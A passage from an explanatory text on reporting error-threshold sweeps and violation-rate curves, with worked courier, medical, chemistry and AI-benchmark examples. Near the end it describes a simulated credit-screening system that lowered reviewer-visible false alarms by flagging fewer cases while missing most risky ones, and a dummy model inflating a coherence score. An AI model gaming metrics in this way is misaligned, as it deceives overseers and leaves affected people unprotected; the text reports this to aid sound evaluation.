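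*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gave a stronger reply. It compared models by their error in predicting text during training. On some multiple-choice exams, performance stayed near chance until this prediction error fell below a certain level. This happened even with a continuous score based on the probabilities the models gave to the answers, so a threshold on the score cannot explain the jumps. An evaluator can look for the same pattern in violation-rate curves from successive versions of a system. If the rate stays flat at every threshold from one version to the next and then falls at all of them together, the choice of threshold did not create the jump.

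## Summarising the curve in one number

A leaderboard needs one number per system, as does a buyer screening forty products. When two systems' curves cross, any single number will rank them wrongly for some users, and how the evaluator calculates the number determines which users.

### The area under the curve

Consider a single delivery whose predicted time was off by 6 minutes. It is a violation at every threshold below 6 and at no threshold from 6 upwards, so its own curve is a rectangle with a height of 1 and a width of 6. The area of that rectangle is 6, the size of the error. A system's curve is the average of the rectangles for all its cases, so the area under it is the average error:

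∫ V(τ) dτ = mean of E, with the integral running from zero to infinity.

For the courier products, the areas are 8.1 and 5.1 minutes. The first product's forty-minute error alone contributes 4 of its 8.1 minutes.

The mean gives little information about the violation rate at any particular threshold. Because the curve never rises, a rectangle of width τ and height V(τ) always fits under it, so V(τ) cannot exceed the mean divided by τ. For the first courier product at 20 minutes, this gives an upper limit of 40.5%, but the measured rate is 10%.

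If the sweep stops at a threshold T, the area is the mean of min(E, T), which counts every error above T as T. Stopping at 10 minutes reduces the first product's area to 4.6 minutes and leaves the second's at 5.1, so the first product now looks better. The order reverses when the sweep ends at 12.5 minutes.

Bi and Bennett plot the share of predictions within tolerance, so the corresponding area lies above their curve. They say this area always underestimates the expected error because it leaves out errors beyond the largest one in the sample. That does not explain why, for one model, the area was 0.2209 but the sample's mean absolute error was 0.2215, since both come from the same errors.

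The gap arises because joining the points on the curve with straight lines cuts the corners off the steps. This lowers the area by roughly the largest error divided by twice the number of cases. With only ten deliveries, the first courier product's area would drop from 8.1 to 6.05 minutes. If the evaluator draws the curve in steps, the area is exactly the sample mean of the errors, which is an unbiased estimate of the expected error.

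### Choosing weights means choosing a loss function

An evaluator who knows something about the users can give more weight to the thresholds they are likely to need. These weights form a tolerance distribution, where w(τ) is the density of users' thresholds and W(e) is the share of users whose threshold is below e.

Now pick a user and a case at random. If the case has an error of size E, it is a violation for this user when the user's threshold is below E, which has probability W(E). Averaging over all cases gives

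average violation rate = ∫ V(τ) w(τ) dτ = mean of W(E).

The function W assigns each error a loss between 0 and 1, so choosing weights for the thresholds is the same as choosing a loss function.

| Weights on the thresholds | Cost of an error of size E |
|---|---|
| All on one threshold τ₀ | 0 up to τ₀, then 1 |
| Equal from 0 to T | E/T, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Equal from a to b | 0 up to a, then (E − a)/(b − a), up to a maximum of 1 |
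| Equal for each doubling, from a to b | 0 up to a, then ln(E/a)/ln(b/a), up to a maximum of 1 |
| Proportional to τ, from 0 to T | E²/T², up to a maximum of 1 |

The first row gives the ordinary violation rate. If no error is larger than T, the second row gives the mean error divided by T, and the last gives the mean squared error divided by T².

Conversely, any bounded loss that never falls as the error grows becomes a tolerance distribution once the evaluator rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Decision theorists have a similar result for gains, in which the expected utility of a choice is the probability that its outcome meets an uncertain target. *Utility-Probability Duality* credits this interpretation to Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1996) and to Bordley and LiCalzi (2000).

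The result requires the target to be independent of the outcome, as *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) points out. For violation rates, this means that strict and lenient users must have equally difficult cases. Suppose half of the first courier product's customers have a threshold of 2 minutes and the other half 10 minutes. The curve gives an average violation rate of (60% + 20%)/2 = 40%. But if the strict customers placed the five deliveries with the largest errors, all five are violations and none of the lenient customers' deliveries are, so the true average is 50%.

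### Why equal weights are an assumption

Suppose system A always has an error of 0.1, while system B has an error of 1.0 in one case out of ten and is otherwise exactly right. A's curve is at 100% up to a threshold of 0.1 and at zero from there on. B's is at 10% all the way to 1.0. The area under each is 0.1, but equal weights over different ranges give different results:

| Range of thresholds | System A | System B |
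|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0% | 10% |

An evaluator who reports only the average over thresholds from 0 to 0.2 would recommend B, while one who reports only the average from 0.5 to 1 would recommend A. Weighting all thresholds equally assumes that users' thresholds are spread evenly over the chosen range and that nobody has a threshold outside it.

They also depend on the scale. If the courier company's customers have thresholds between 2 and 10 minutes, the evaluator could give equal weight to each minute or to each doubling:

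| Weights | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each minute, 0 to 40 | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Equal for each minute, 2 to 10 | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Equal for each doubling, 2 to 10 | 43.0% | 57.3% |

The second product is clearly better in the first row, the two are nearly equal in the second, and the first product is clearly better in the third. Someone who averages the rates in a table with logarithmically spaced thresholds uses weights like those in the last row, perhaps without realising it.

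Some scores are computed over a range that depends on the systems under test. For each search method, *LLM-First Search* (2025) plots the share of tasks on which the method performs within a given distance of the best method for that task. It then takes the area under that curve up to the point where every method's curve has levelled off. Adding one very weak method can therefore extend the range and raise the scores of all the others.

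Calculating two averages with different weights can help. Bi and Bennett prove that if the mean absolute error and the mean squared error rank two models differently, the models' curves must cross. They also say that the ranking can be trusted if the two measures agree, but this claim is too strong. The second courier product has the lower mean absolute error (5.1 against 8.1) and mean squared error (26.7 against 197.3), yet the first is still the right one for a restaurant that needs predictions accurate to within 2 minutes.

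### Cutoffs that are unknown until deployment

The same problem arises in tasks where a user turns a prediction into a yes-or-no decision. *Binarised Regression Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, Ferri and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an estate agent who predicts the largest mortgage each customer can get. The cutoff changes with each house that comes up for sale, because the agent offers it only to customers who can afford it.

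The cutoff here applies to the predicted quantity, not to the size of the error, and a mistake occurs when the prediction and the true value are on opposite sides of it. Suppose a customer can borrow $300,000 but the model predicts $260,000. The agent would wrongly exclude this customer for any house priced between the two figures, a range of $40,000, which is also the absolute error. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot the share of these mistakes at every cutoff and prove that the area under the curve is the mean absolute error. Unlike a violation-rate curve, this curve can rise as well as fall, but the area under both is the same.

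If only cutoffs between a and b matter, the evaluator first moves any predicted or true value outside that range to the nearer endpoint. For houses priced from $280,000 to $350,000, the prediction of $260,000 becomes $280,000, so that customer's error adds $20,000 to the total instead of $40,000.

The mean absolute error is the right summary if all cutoffs are equally likely, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic. They collected 20 prediction tasks and judged which cutoffs each was likely to need. None called for equal weights over the full range, though three called for equal weights over a narrow range. In their housing data, three quarters of the values are below $300,000, so equal weights from zero to $1 million put 70% of the weight on prices above $300,000, where only a quarter of the values lie.

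Restricting the range can change which model is best. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict a patient's risk of breast cancer. Doctors may prescribe a preventive drug, tamoxifen, if the risk exceeds a cutoff, but there is no agreement on whether the cutoff should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%.

A common measure for such models is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). It equals the average harm from wrong decisions across all cutoffs from 0 to 100%, weighted equally, when each cutoff reflects the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. Log loss, another common measure, gives more weight to cutoffs near 0 and 100%. Lower scores are better on both.

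| Model | Brier score, all cutoffs | Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Model adjusted for a 2% cutoff | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |
| Each of the other three models | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |

The adjusted model is the worst over all cutoffs but the best over those that doctors might use, and log loss gives the same reversal. This is expected of a model built for a 2% cutoff, but a clinic that looked only at the usual scores would have rejected it.

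Flores and colleagues recommend equal weights within the plausible range because practitioners cannot easily justify more elaborate ones. This is reasonable for a range as narrow as 1.66% to 3%, where other weights would make little difference. But over a wide range, the choice between equal steps and equal ratios can decide the ranking, as it did for the courier products.

An average of yes-or-no mistakes also leaves out how serious each mistake is. *Binarised Regression with Instance-Varying Costs* (Dirks and Poole, 2020) describes a mine that processes rock only if it contains enough copper to be profitable. If the break-even point is 0.30% copper, processing rock with 0.10% wastes far more money than processing rock with 0.29%. Dirks and Poole therefore plot profit against the ratio of the copper price to the processing cost. In their test of two sensors, one was more profitable at ratios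 from 1.4 to 2.5, so the choice depended on a price the mine's operators could not know in advance.

The meaning of an area also depends on what the evaluator varies. Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems*, adds the same amount to every prediction, varies that amount, and plots the total overestimate against the total underestimate. The area over this curve is proportional to the variance of the errors. A model that always predicts deliveries five minutes too late would therefore have an area of zero, the best possible score, although its mean error is five minutes. Anyone who reports an "area over the curve" has to say which curve it is.

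### The averaged score in EvoWeb

EvoWeb, developed by Nukrai and colleagues, tests AI agents that build a web application over ten requests. In this test, a user with tolerance t leaves after the first request that scores below t. Q(t) is the average accuracy, with unreached requests counted as zero. The main score, the Grade, is the area under Q(t) from t = 0 to t = 1, which gives every tolerance equal weight.

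The Grade has a simple formula. Let a_r be the accuracy of request r, and let m_r be the lowest accuracy among the first r requests, with m₀ = 1. A user reaches request r only if their tolerance is no higher than m_{r−1}. With equal weights, the share of users who do so is also m_{r−1}, so

Grade = (1/R) Σ a_r m_{r−1}.

For the agent that scored 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 on five requests, the Grade is

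(1 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6)/5 = 0.684.

To use other weights, the evaluator replaces m_{r−1} with the share of users whose tolerance is no higher than m_{r−1}. If users' tolerances are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the same agent's score drops to 0.508.

Because Q(t) never rises as users become stricter, any weighting gives a score between Q(1), where users leave after the first imperfect result, and Q(0), where they never leave. For this agent, the limits are 0.36 and 0.86. These are some of the published results for 14 models:

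| Model | Strict end, Q(1) | Grade | Lenient end, Q(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.208 | 0.694 | 0.897 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.164 | 0.684 | 0.854 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.608 | 0.859 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.096 | 0.552 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T-A95B | 0.173 | 0.503 | 0.774 |

Fable 5 comes first in all three columns, but its score depends heavily on how strict the user is. At the strict end, it delivers the equivalent of about two of the ten requests before the user leaves. Among the seven closed models, it has the highest curve at every tolerance, so no choice of weights would put another of them ahead of it.

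Qwen3.8 is ninth by Grade but second at the strict end, where it beats six models that do better at the lenient end. One possible reason is that its applications tend either to work perfectly or to break outright. They had errors while running after 15.4% of requests, compared with at most 6.1% for the eight models with higher Grades. Qwen3.8's second place is uncertain because Nukrai and colleagues ran it and third-placed Kimi K3 only once each, and the two are just 0.009 apart. They decline to rank Fable 5 above Kimi K3 by Grade because the difference of 0.010 is within the variation between runs.

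No model's rank changes by more than two places between the lenient end and the Grade, so readers can learn little from the Grade about the ranking for strict users. Half of its weight goes to users with tolerances below 0.5, who would keep going after a request that scored only 0.5, and there may be few such people among paying customers. Nukrai and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is "an aggregation convention rather than an assumption-free summary", and they publish both ends of the range so that readers can see how much the weighting matters.

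Like Q(t), the Grade penalises early faults more than late ones. If one of ten requests scores 0.5 and the rest are perfect, the Grade is 0.50 when the fault comes first and 0.95 when it comes last. This weighting is appropriate if disappointed users leave, but it exaggerates how much the timing of a fault matters if they stay.

### Fixing the rate instead of the threshold

An evaluator can choose a violation rate and report the threshold that achieves it, rather than choosing the threshold first. The total deviation index does this. For a rate p, the reported threshold is the smallest τ for which V(τ) is at most p. If p is 1%, this is the error size exceeded in 1% of cases, also called the 99th percentile. To find it on the plot, the reader starts at 1% on the vertical axis and reads across to the curve, then down to the threshold.

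Pernot and Savin (2018), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, recommend publishing the error size exceeded in 5% of cases. They compared nine methods for calculating the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms, using about 220 molecules. Three methods had almost the same mean error, in kilocalories per mole per atom:

| Method | Mean error | V(0.5) | V(1) | V(2) | Error exceeded in 5% of cases |
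|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B97-1 | 0.85 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2.5 |
| CAM-B3LYP | 0.90 | 38% | 24% | 14% | 3.9 |
| PBE0 | 0.92 | 51% | 32% | 10% | 3.0 |

CAM-B3LYP suits a chemist who needs errors below 0.5, and B97-1 suits one who mainly wants to avoid large errors, but neither choice can be made from the mean errors alone. Across the nine methods, between 24% and 37% of molecules had an error larger than the method's own mean. If the errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, this share would be about 42% for every method, according to *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking* (2020).

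Pernot and Savin argue that people can agree on an acceptable failure rate more easily than on an acceptable error, because the rate does not depend on the quantity measured. A hospital might accept a large error in one reading out of 100 for both blood pressure and temperature, although the errors are in different units.

Estimating quantiles at low rates takes many cases. With fewer than about 100 molecules, Pernot and Savin could not reliably tell the error exceeded in 10% of cases from the one exceeded in 5%. Even with about 220, the 95% confidence interval for PBE0's figure in the last column ran from 2.5 to 4.0, overlapping those of both other methods. By the 3/n rule, an evaluator needs about 300 independent cases before even the largest observed error is a valid 95% upper limit on the error exceeded in 1% of cases.

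A quantile can also change abruptly where the curve is flat. For system B, which is wrong by 1.0 in one case out of ten, the error exceeded in at most 10% of cases is 0, but the error exceeded in at most 5% is 1.0. If a curve has a long plateau, the evaluator should avoid setting the rate near its height. A violation rate, by contrast, changes most where the curve is steep.

### Which summary to use

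When researchers compare AI agents across many games, a few extreme scores often dominate the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same advice and notes that the interquartile mean uses more information than the median. But for error sizes, the worst quarter may matter most. System B's interquartile mean is zero even though it makes mistakes.

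The 2021 paper also recommends the "optimality gap", the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. If error is measured as that shortfall, the optimality gap is the mean error, which equals the area under the violation-rate curve.

| Summary | When to use it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate at one threshold | The deployment threshold is known | How the system does at any other threshold |
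| Mean error | Harm is proportional to error size, as when a company pays for each minute of delay | Whether errors are frequent and small or rare and large |
| Average violation rate with chosen weights | The evaluator has evidence about the thresholds users need | How users with unusual thresholds fare |
| Error quantile | Users agree on an acceptable failure rate but not on an acceptable error | How large the errors beyond the quantile are |
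| Interquartile mean | The question is about typical performance and someone has checked the extreme cases separately | The whole tail |

When users' thresholds are unknown, the average violation rate across thresholds is usually the best single number to report, because its weights make explicit which users it is for. If there is room for two numbers, the mean error and an error quantile work well together. For example, systems A and B both have a mean error of 0.1, but the 95th-percentile error is 0.1 for A and 1.0 for B.

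## Writing the report so that a later user can apply their own threshold

A single number that summarizes violation rates across thresholds is useful only to users whose needs match the weights it gives those thresholds. Other users need the violation rate at their own threshold, perhaps years later, when they can no longer ask the evaluator what counted as an error or which cases the test left out. The report has to include enough information for them to find that rate, see how certain it is and judge whether it applies to their own cases.

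### What to include

The report should first state the error measure and its unit, in enough detail for a reader to recompute one error by hand. "Error in minutes" is too vague, because a user who cares only about late deliveries needs to know whether early ones also count as errors.

The report next describes the population the cases came from, how the evaluator drew them, any exclusions, and any groups of related cases. Feng, for example, states that the texts in JevBench are synthetic, in English and between 66 and 382 words long. A firm that handles long Spanish contracts can then see that the rates may not apply to its contracts.

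The report should give the reason for each end of the range of thresholds and state whether the evaluator fixed the range before seeing the results. It should also give the noise floor, even if it is zero. Feng sent the same request three times to each of 22 self-hosted models and got identical answers from each. Two of five hosted models varied, by an average of 0.002 and 0.010. A reader can conclude that a threshold of 0.02 is still meaningful for these models, although Feng used 0.05.

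The curve needs a confidence band, and a table beside it should give the number of violations and the number of cases at a few thresholds. Percentages without denominators are easy to misread. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a credit-screening system that reached a decision in 55.1% of the 3,582 cases where it lacked the evidence to do so. That is about 8.6% of all 23,000 cases. Akhtyamov prints the denominator next to each rate, so readers can work out either figure.

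A report that compares systems should also list any crossings.

Finally, the evaluator should release the error for every case, with any group labels. This is often possible even when the cases themselves must stay private. Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, tested software that transcribes ancient Greek papyri from photographs. They released each papyrus's identifier, the software's transcription and the scores, but not the photographs, which belong to museums and libraries.

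### A sample report

Here is a short report on an invented product. It is complete except for the plot.

#### ArriveBy 2.1: errors in predicted delivery times

The error size is the difference in minutes, early or late, between the arrival time ArriveBy predicted when the van left the depot and the time the driver's handset recorded. A delivery without a prediction counts as a violation at every threshold.

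**Cases.** The testers drew 2,000 driver shifts at random from all those that one courier company ran in Manchester in March 2026, and took one delivery at random from each shift. All the deliveries were by van.

The testers fixed five thresholds, from 2 to 40 minutes, after a pilot of 200 other deliveries. They started at 2 minutes because the handset and a satellite tracker disagreed by more than 1 minute on 31 pilot deliveries but by more than 2 minutes on only six. They stopped at 40 minutes because predicting the district's average time was accurate to within 40 minutes on 198 of the 200.

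**Reference thresholds.** Before the main test, the company's restaurant customers asked for predictions within 5 minutes and its office customers for predictions within 20.

| Threshold | Violations in 2,000 | Rate | 95% limits | Violations, version 2.0 | Violations, district average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1,120 | 56.0% | 53.1% to 58.9% | 1,236 | 1,720 |
| 5 minutes (restaurants) | 520 | 26.0% | 23.5% to 28.6% | 610 | 1,334 |
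| 10 minutes | 180 | 9.0% | 7.4% to 10.8% | 194 | 762 |
| 20 minutes (offices) | 46 | 2.3% | 1.5% to 3.3% | 22 | 208 |
| 40 minutes | 14 | 0.7% | 0.3% to 1.3% | 5 | 25 |

We can be 95% confident that the limits hold at all five thresholds simultaneously. On the plot, a 95% band extends 3.0 percentage points above and below the curve along its entire length.

The violation-rate curves for versions 2.1 and 2.0 cross at an error threshold of 13 minutes. At 5 minutes, version 2.1's violation rate is 4.5 percentage points lower than version 2.0's (limits 2.0 to 7.0). At 20 minutes, it is 1.2 points higher (limits 0.3 to 2.1).

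**Coverage.** Version 2.1 gave a prediction for 1,994 of the 2,000 deliveries, and version 2.0 for all of them.

**Conclusions.** Version 2.1 is better for restaurants but still misses their threshold on about one delivery in four. Offices should stay with version 2.0. The test did not cover other cities, bicycle couriers or the weeks before Christmas.

**Data.** The accompanying file lists the signed error of both versions on each delivery, with the date, hour and district.

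### A misleading version of the same results

A marketing department could describe the same test like this:

> ArriveBy 2.1 is our most robust release yet. In a test on almost 2,000 real deliveries, 91.3% of its predictions were accurate and only 0.4% were seriously wrong. It made up to 15% fewer errors than version 2.0 and beat it at every threshold from 2 to 10 minutes. It is ready for any delivery business.

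All the numbers are correct, but a customer would be badly misled.

| Claim | Fault |
|---|---|
| "most robust release yet" | It names no threshold, and at 20 minutes version 2.0 has fewer than half as many violations. |
| "almost 2,000 real deliveries" | It leaves out the six deliveries without a prediction, and does not mention that the rest were van deliveries in one city in one month. |
| "91.3% of its predictions were accurate" | "Accurate" means within 10 minutes. Only 74% of deliveries had a prediction within the 5 minutes that restaurants need. |
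| "only 0.4% were seriously wrong" | "Seriously" means by more than 40 minutes. The figure comes from eight deliveries and has no confidence limits, and version 2.0 did better, at 0.25%. |
| "up to 15% fewer errors" | This is the relative drop at 5 minutes, the most flattering row of the table. At 10 minutes it is 7%. |
| "beat it at every threshold from 2 to 10 minutes" | The range stops just short of the crossing at 13 minutes. |
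| "ready for any delivery business" | Nobody tested other cities, seasons or vehicles. |

The customer could not discover most of these faults, because the marketing version comes with neither a table nor the individual errors.

### Which claims a sweep supports

A supported claim includes the threshold, the rate and the kind of case, as in "On van deliveries in Manchester in March, ArriveBy 2.1 was off by more than 20 minutes 2.3% of the time." A comparison is also supported if it includes the threshold, as in "Version 2.1 has fewer violations than version 2.0 at 5 minutes." To claim that a system meets a requirement, the evaluator also needs the user to specify an acceptable rate.

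A sweep does not justify calling a system "safe" or "robust" without stating a threshold, because almost any system passes if the threshold is lenient enough. Such words can mislead even when formally defined. *A novel graphical evaluation of agreement* treats any concordance above 0.75 as excellent. Its two breathing meters qualify, although the smaller one was unfit for clinical use.

Oh makes a similar complaint about "state of the art", a phrase that often appears in more than 30% of abstracts at major AI conferences. Oh would replace it with wording such as "ranks first on this benchmark", but concedes that readers may still infer that the model is better in general. Oh therefore recommends adding how often the model wins and by how much. The equivalent for a threshold sweep is to state the threshold with the rate wherever the result appears, including in the abstract and the press release.

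An evaluator also cannot claim that a stricter threshold is always more cautious. In Akhtyamov's simulation, an automatic gate rejected any change to the credit-screening rules that turned more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions into errors. In the hardest setting, random noise alone pushed the right change over this limit in five of ten runs, so the gate blocked it, and the average false-alarm rate stayed at 18.1%. With a limit of 1%, the right change got through in all ten runs and the rate fell to 2.1%. The gate let no harmful change through at either limit, so the experiment shows a drawback of the stricter limit but not what it protects against.

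### Disputed margins in medicine and statistics

Doctors who use a risk prediction face a similar problem, because they disagree about how high a risk should be before they act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a plot that medical researchers use for this. The horizontal axis is the threshold probability p, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would intervene. The vertical axis is the net benefit:

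sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × p/(1 − p).

The first term counts the sick patients the test finds, and the second counts the healthy patients it flags, weighted by how much the doctor minds treating them. A doctor with a threshold of 10% considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so the weight, p/(1 − p), is 1/9.

In their invented example, 10% of the patients have a dangerous prostate cancer, and a test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. The formula gives these net benefits, in cancers found per 100 patients:

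| Threshold probability | Biopsy if the test is positive | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | −12.5 | 0 |

The first two curves cross at about 7%. Doctors with a lower threshold should biopsy everyone, and those with a higher one do better with the test.

Vickers and colleagues write about decision cutoffs, but their advice on reporting applies to error thresholds too. They insist that researchers first settle the reasonable range of thresholds by weighing the harms. They stop their own plot at 20% because they think no doctor or patient could reasonably demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. They call it a fundamental misunderstanding to find where a model does best and then recommend that threshold. If the best option changes within the reasonable range, they would normally conclude that the benefit is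 unproven, or that the model helps only people with certain preferences.

Two medical papers show how to publish a wide curve and still commit to a range. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but bases its interpretation on 0.05 to 0.30, a range fixed in advance. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* supplements its curve with the consequences per 1,000 patients at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. Many readers will find these figures easier to use than net benefit.

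Statisticians also disagree about when a difference is small enough to ignore. One approach is to define a region of practical equivalence around zero. In a trial comparing the weights of two groups of patients, for example, researchers might treat any difference of up to 1 kg as no difference (*Analysis of Bayesian posterior significance and effect size indices*). *Making 'null effects' informative* sets out the usual rule, which compares this region with the interval that contains the 95% most credible values of the difference. If the interval lies entirely outside the region, the researchers conclude there is a difference. If it lies entirely inside, they accept that the groups are practically equivalent. Otherwise they remain undecided.

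Suppose the interval for the difference between the groups runs from 0.3 to 1.4 kg. With an equivalence region of ±0.2 kg there is a difference, with ±1 kg the result is undecided, and with ±2 kg the groups are equivalent. A plot of the conclusion against the margin would show the conclusion changing at 0.3 and 1.4 kg, and readers could look up the result for their own margin.

Clinical trials show why this is useful. An equivalence test asks whether the difference between two treatments is smaller than a margin, which researchers are supposed to fix in advance. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) describes two trials of ximelagatran, a stroke-prevention drug. Both showed that it was not worse than the standard drug by more than the planned margin of 2 percentage points. An advisory committee of the US regulator, the FDA, then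 judged the margin too generous, and the FDA refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage. In another case, the maker of an inhaled insulin had set no equivalence margin. The FDA's statistician applied the usual margin for insulins, 0.4 points on a blood-sugar measure, and accepted the claim of equivalence because the confidence interval reached only 0.3.

For each margin, Campbell and Gustafson plot the significance level needed to claim equivalence. The level is 50% when the margin equals the observed difference, and it falls as the margin widens. Hauck and Anderson had proposed such a plot in 1986, but only as an informal aid.

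Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose replacing the fixed margin with the smallest margin that the data support at a confidence level chosen in advance, so that people with different needs can each compare it with their own limit. They prove that if the loss from a decision never falls as the true difference grows, the reported margin also gives an upper limit on that loss, with the same confidence. Readers can't validly choose the confidence level after seeing a curve of margins at different confidence levels, unless the curve is built from the e-values that Koobs and Koning use. A violation-rate curve with a simultaneous band avoids this problem because its confidence level is fixed and only the threshold varies.

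The statistician Ng objected to such margins in 2003 because a second, identical trial would confirm the smallest passing margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a procedure should be judged by how well it guides decisions, and that an upper limit is more useful than a pass at a margin nobody can defend. That is a fair answer for someone who has to decide now, but Ng's point still matters to anyone who plans to repeat the test, because a system that only just met a threshold the first time could easily miss it the second time.

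### Why a low violation rate needs a measure of usefulness beside it

Some systems rarely break a rule because they do nothing useful. For example, Feng's dummy model gives every answer the same probability, so it is only 39.8% accurate. It still scores 89.4 for coherence, compared with 83.9 for the best real model.

The score follows from the kinds of law in JevBench, which fall into five equally weighted groups. The laws in four groups require an answer to stay the same, keep its order or keep its proportions when the question changes. Equal probabilities satisfy these laws, so the dummy scores 100 in each of the four. The fifth group tests whether probabilities add up correctly. For example, if two of four options merge, the merged option should get ½, but the dummy gives each of the three resulting options ⅓, an error of 0.17. It satisfies eight of the 17 laws in this group, or 47.1%.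 The overall score is (4 × 100 + 47.1)/5 = 89.4.

An evaluator can identify the dummy from its accuracy, but accuracy can miss other ways of gaming the violation rate. If a developer made a real model's probabilities more even without changing the most likely answer, accuracy would stay the same while coherence would approach 89.4. The Brier score, where lower is better, would get worse if the developer flattened the probabilities too far. It is 0.602 for the dummy and between 0.145 and 0.541 for the real models. The evaluator should therefore choose a measure of usefulness that gets worse when a developer games the violation rate.

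Akhtyamov's simulation shows how a system can come to miss more cases as its false alarms fall, without anyone intending it. Without the gate, the credit-screening system adopted any change that reduced the mistakes reviewers could see. Reviewers checked every case it flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw nearly all the false alarms and few of the missed cases. In one setting, the system cut its false-alarm rate from 36.9% to 2.0%, as low as with the ideal rule, by flagging fewer cases, and the share of risky cases it missed rose from 1.8% to an average of 79.7%.

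### Finding the tolerance from the task

A user who has a task but no threshold can find one by making the input gradually worse until the task starts to fail. Repushko and Chepel did this for four tasks that scholars might do with automatic transcriptions of papyri. They started with 63,846 published Greek texts and removed everything editors had added. They then introduced errors at exact rates from 1% to 50% of the letters, and ran search methods and small models that they had trained on error-free text.

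Their tolerance is the highest error rate at which the lower confidence limit on performance, averaged over several models or methods, is at least 90% of performance on perfect text. The same has to be true at every lower rate they tested.

| Task | Tolerated share of wrong letters |
|---|---|
| Telling everyday documents from literature | 20% |
| Identifying one of four document types | 7.5% |
| Identifying one of 16 subtypes | 5% |
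| Searching for words and phrases | 5% |
| Dating | 3% |

The acceptable error rate varies even within one task. It was 20% when searching for strings of 10 to 12 letters, but only 3% for strings of three to six letters.

Repushko and Chepel then checked whether artificial errors do the same damage as real ones. They ran their own transcription program on 373 papyri it had not been trained on, and compared its output with artificial versions containing the same number of errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their best model for document types scored 0.861 on perfect text, 0.823 on the real output and only 0.501 on the artificial versions. They believe the real errors did less damage because they come in runs, which leaves longer stretches of text intact. The tolerances in the table are therefore probably too strict for this program. But only 44 of the papyri had error rates below 10%, too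 few to check the low tolerances for any task except search.

The 90% rule also needs care because it measures the models' performance relative to their performance on perfect text. Even on perfect text, the best model for dating was off by an average of 55 years and put a third of the papyri in the wrong century. Keeping 90% of that performance doesn't help a scholar who needs the right century. A user should first decide what level of performance the task requires, then find the error size at which the models fall below it.

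### From the curve to a decision

Suppose a clinic wants to use ArriveBy 2.1 to schedule collections of blood samples, which spoil if the van is more than 20 minutes late. The clinic should plan for violations on 3.3% of collections, the upper limit at its threshold, rather than the measured 2.3%. These figures also include vans that are more than 20 minutes early, but the released file has signed errors, so the clinic can count only the late ones. If its threshold were 15 minutes, which is not in the table, it could use the upper limit for 10 minutes, 10.8%, because the violation rate never rises as the threshold increases. The plotted band or the individual errors would give a closer figure.

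Next, the clinic has to check that the test cases resemble its own. If it needs collections at 7 a.m., it can use the file to recompute the rate for early deliveries in its district, although the estimate will be imprecise if that subset is small. Differences between cases can matter a great deal. Repushko and Chepel found that their best model for document types tolerated an error rate of only 3% for fragments with fewer than 100 letters, compared with 15% for longer texts. They expect unpublished papyri, the ones scholars most want to transcribe, to be more fragmentary than the published ones in the test.

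The third step is to convert the rate into exposure. If each use has a probability v of a violation and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n uses is

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

A low violation rate can still make at least one violation likely over many uses. Fluri and colleagues measured a rate of 0.09% for the chess engine Leela on rotated and mirrored boards at a threshold of 0.5. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent uses is 1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰ = 59%. The clinic's chance of at least one violation in 50 collections is 69% at the measured rate and 81% at the upper limit, so it needs a plan for spoiled samples either way.

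A user can also use the formula to find the violation rate they need. To keep the chance of any violation in 1,000 uses below 5%, the rate must be below about 0.005%. The evaluator would need around 58,000 cases without a violation to show a rate that low, according to the 3/n rule.

If violations come in clusters, the chance of at least one is lower, but each incident is worse. For example, if 1,000 uses come in 100 batches of ten, and a fault affects a whole batch or none of it, the same rate of 0.09% still gives an expected 0.9 violations. The chance of any violation falls from 59% to 8.6%, but violations now occur ten at a time.

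Finally, the clinic should test the software on fresh collections of its own, with a pass mark fixed beforehand. If it can accept violations on 5% of collections, it could test 500 and pass the software if there are no more than 16 violations. A pass would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. Software with a true rate of 2.3% would pass more than 90% of the time. With only 200 collections, the limit would be four violations, and the same software would fail about half the time.

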